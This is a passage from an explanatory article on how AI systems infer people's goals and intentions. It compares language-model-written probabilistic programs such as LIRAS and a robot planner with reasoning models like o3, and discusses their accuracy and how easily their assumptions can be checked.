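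If people hold a prejudice that also appears in the text they write, comparing the model's judgements with theirs won't reveal it. The researchers knew that names could suggest strength, so they gave all the athletes gender-neutral ones. Outside an experiment, an observer would usually know the person's name, age and much else, and the language model could build assumptions about any of these into its program. Someone can at least read the program and change the 80% figure, but checking whether that figure is right would require data on how hard weak athletes try.

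The robot system also has a richer space of goals than of planners. It assumes that everyone plans well, apart from some noise. If it watched the woman who walks through the square out of habit, it could add "go through the square" as a subgoal, and the specificity reward would favour that program. It has no hypothesis in which she goes that way without wanting to. It also gives zero probability to any goal that the person didn't reach. If she holds a mug over the coaster, then puts it down elsewhere, the system can't infer that she meant to use the coaster, whereas SIPS could recognise the blue gem as the goal of a failed attempt.

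### Can reasoning models do it alone?

The scores from 2025 are a poor guide to what newer models can do. In Ying and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's average correlation with people was 0.14, and o3's was 0.63. On four of the five versions of the gem game, o3 already agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other, so a better model could hardly improve on it. o3 was far behind LIRAS mainly where an agent had false or incomplete beliefs, or where o3 had to infer how much the agent valued things, and a later model could have closed those gaps.

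The robot tests used a newer language model, and the planner's scores still made a large difference. But the language model had to write a program that matched the person's intention exactly, from a long video, which is much harder than rating four gems. Wong and colleagues didn't test reasoning models. They expect such models to be better both at answering directly and at writing programs, so the hybrid might improve too.

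Keeping the calculation separate also makes the assumptions behind a conclusion easier to check and correct. When Ying and colleagues asked o3 to justify its answers, they found factual mistakes and illogical statements, even where its ratings resembled people's. An observer can't tell from such a justification which assumption to correct. In LIRAS, an observer who doubts a conclusion can check which goals the language model listed and what it assumed the agent knew, change either one and run the inference again.
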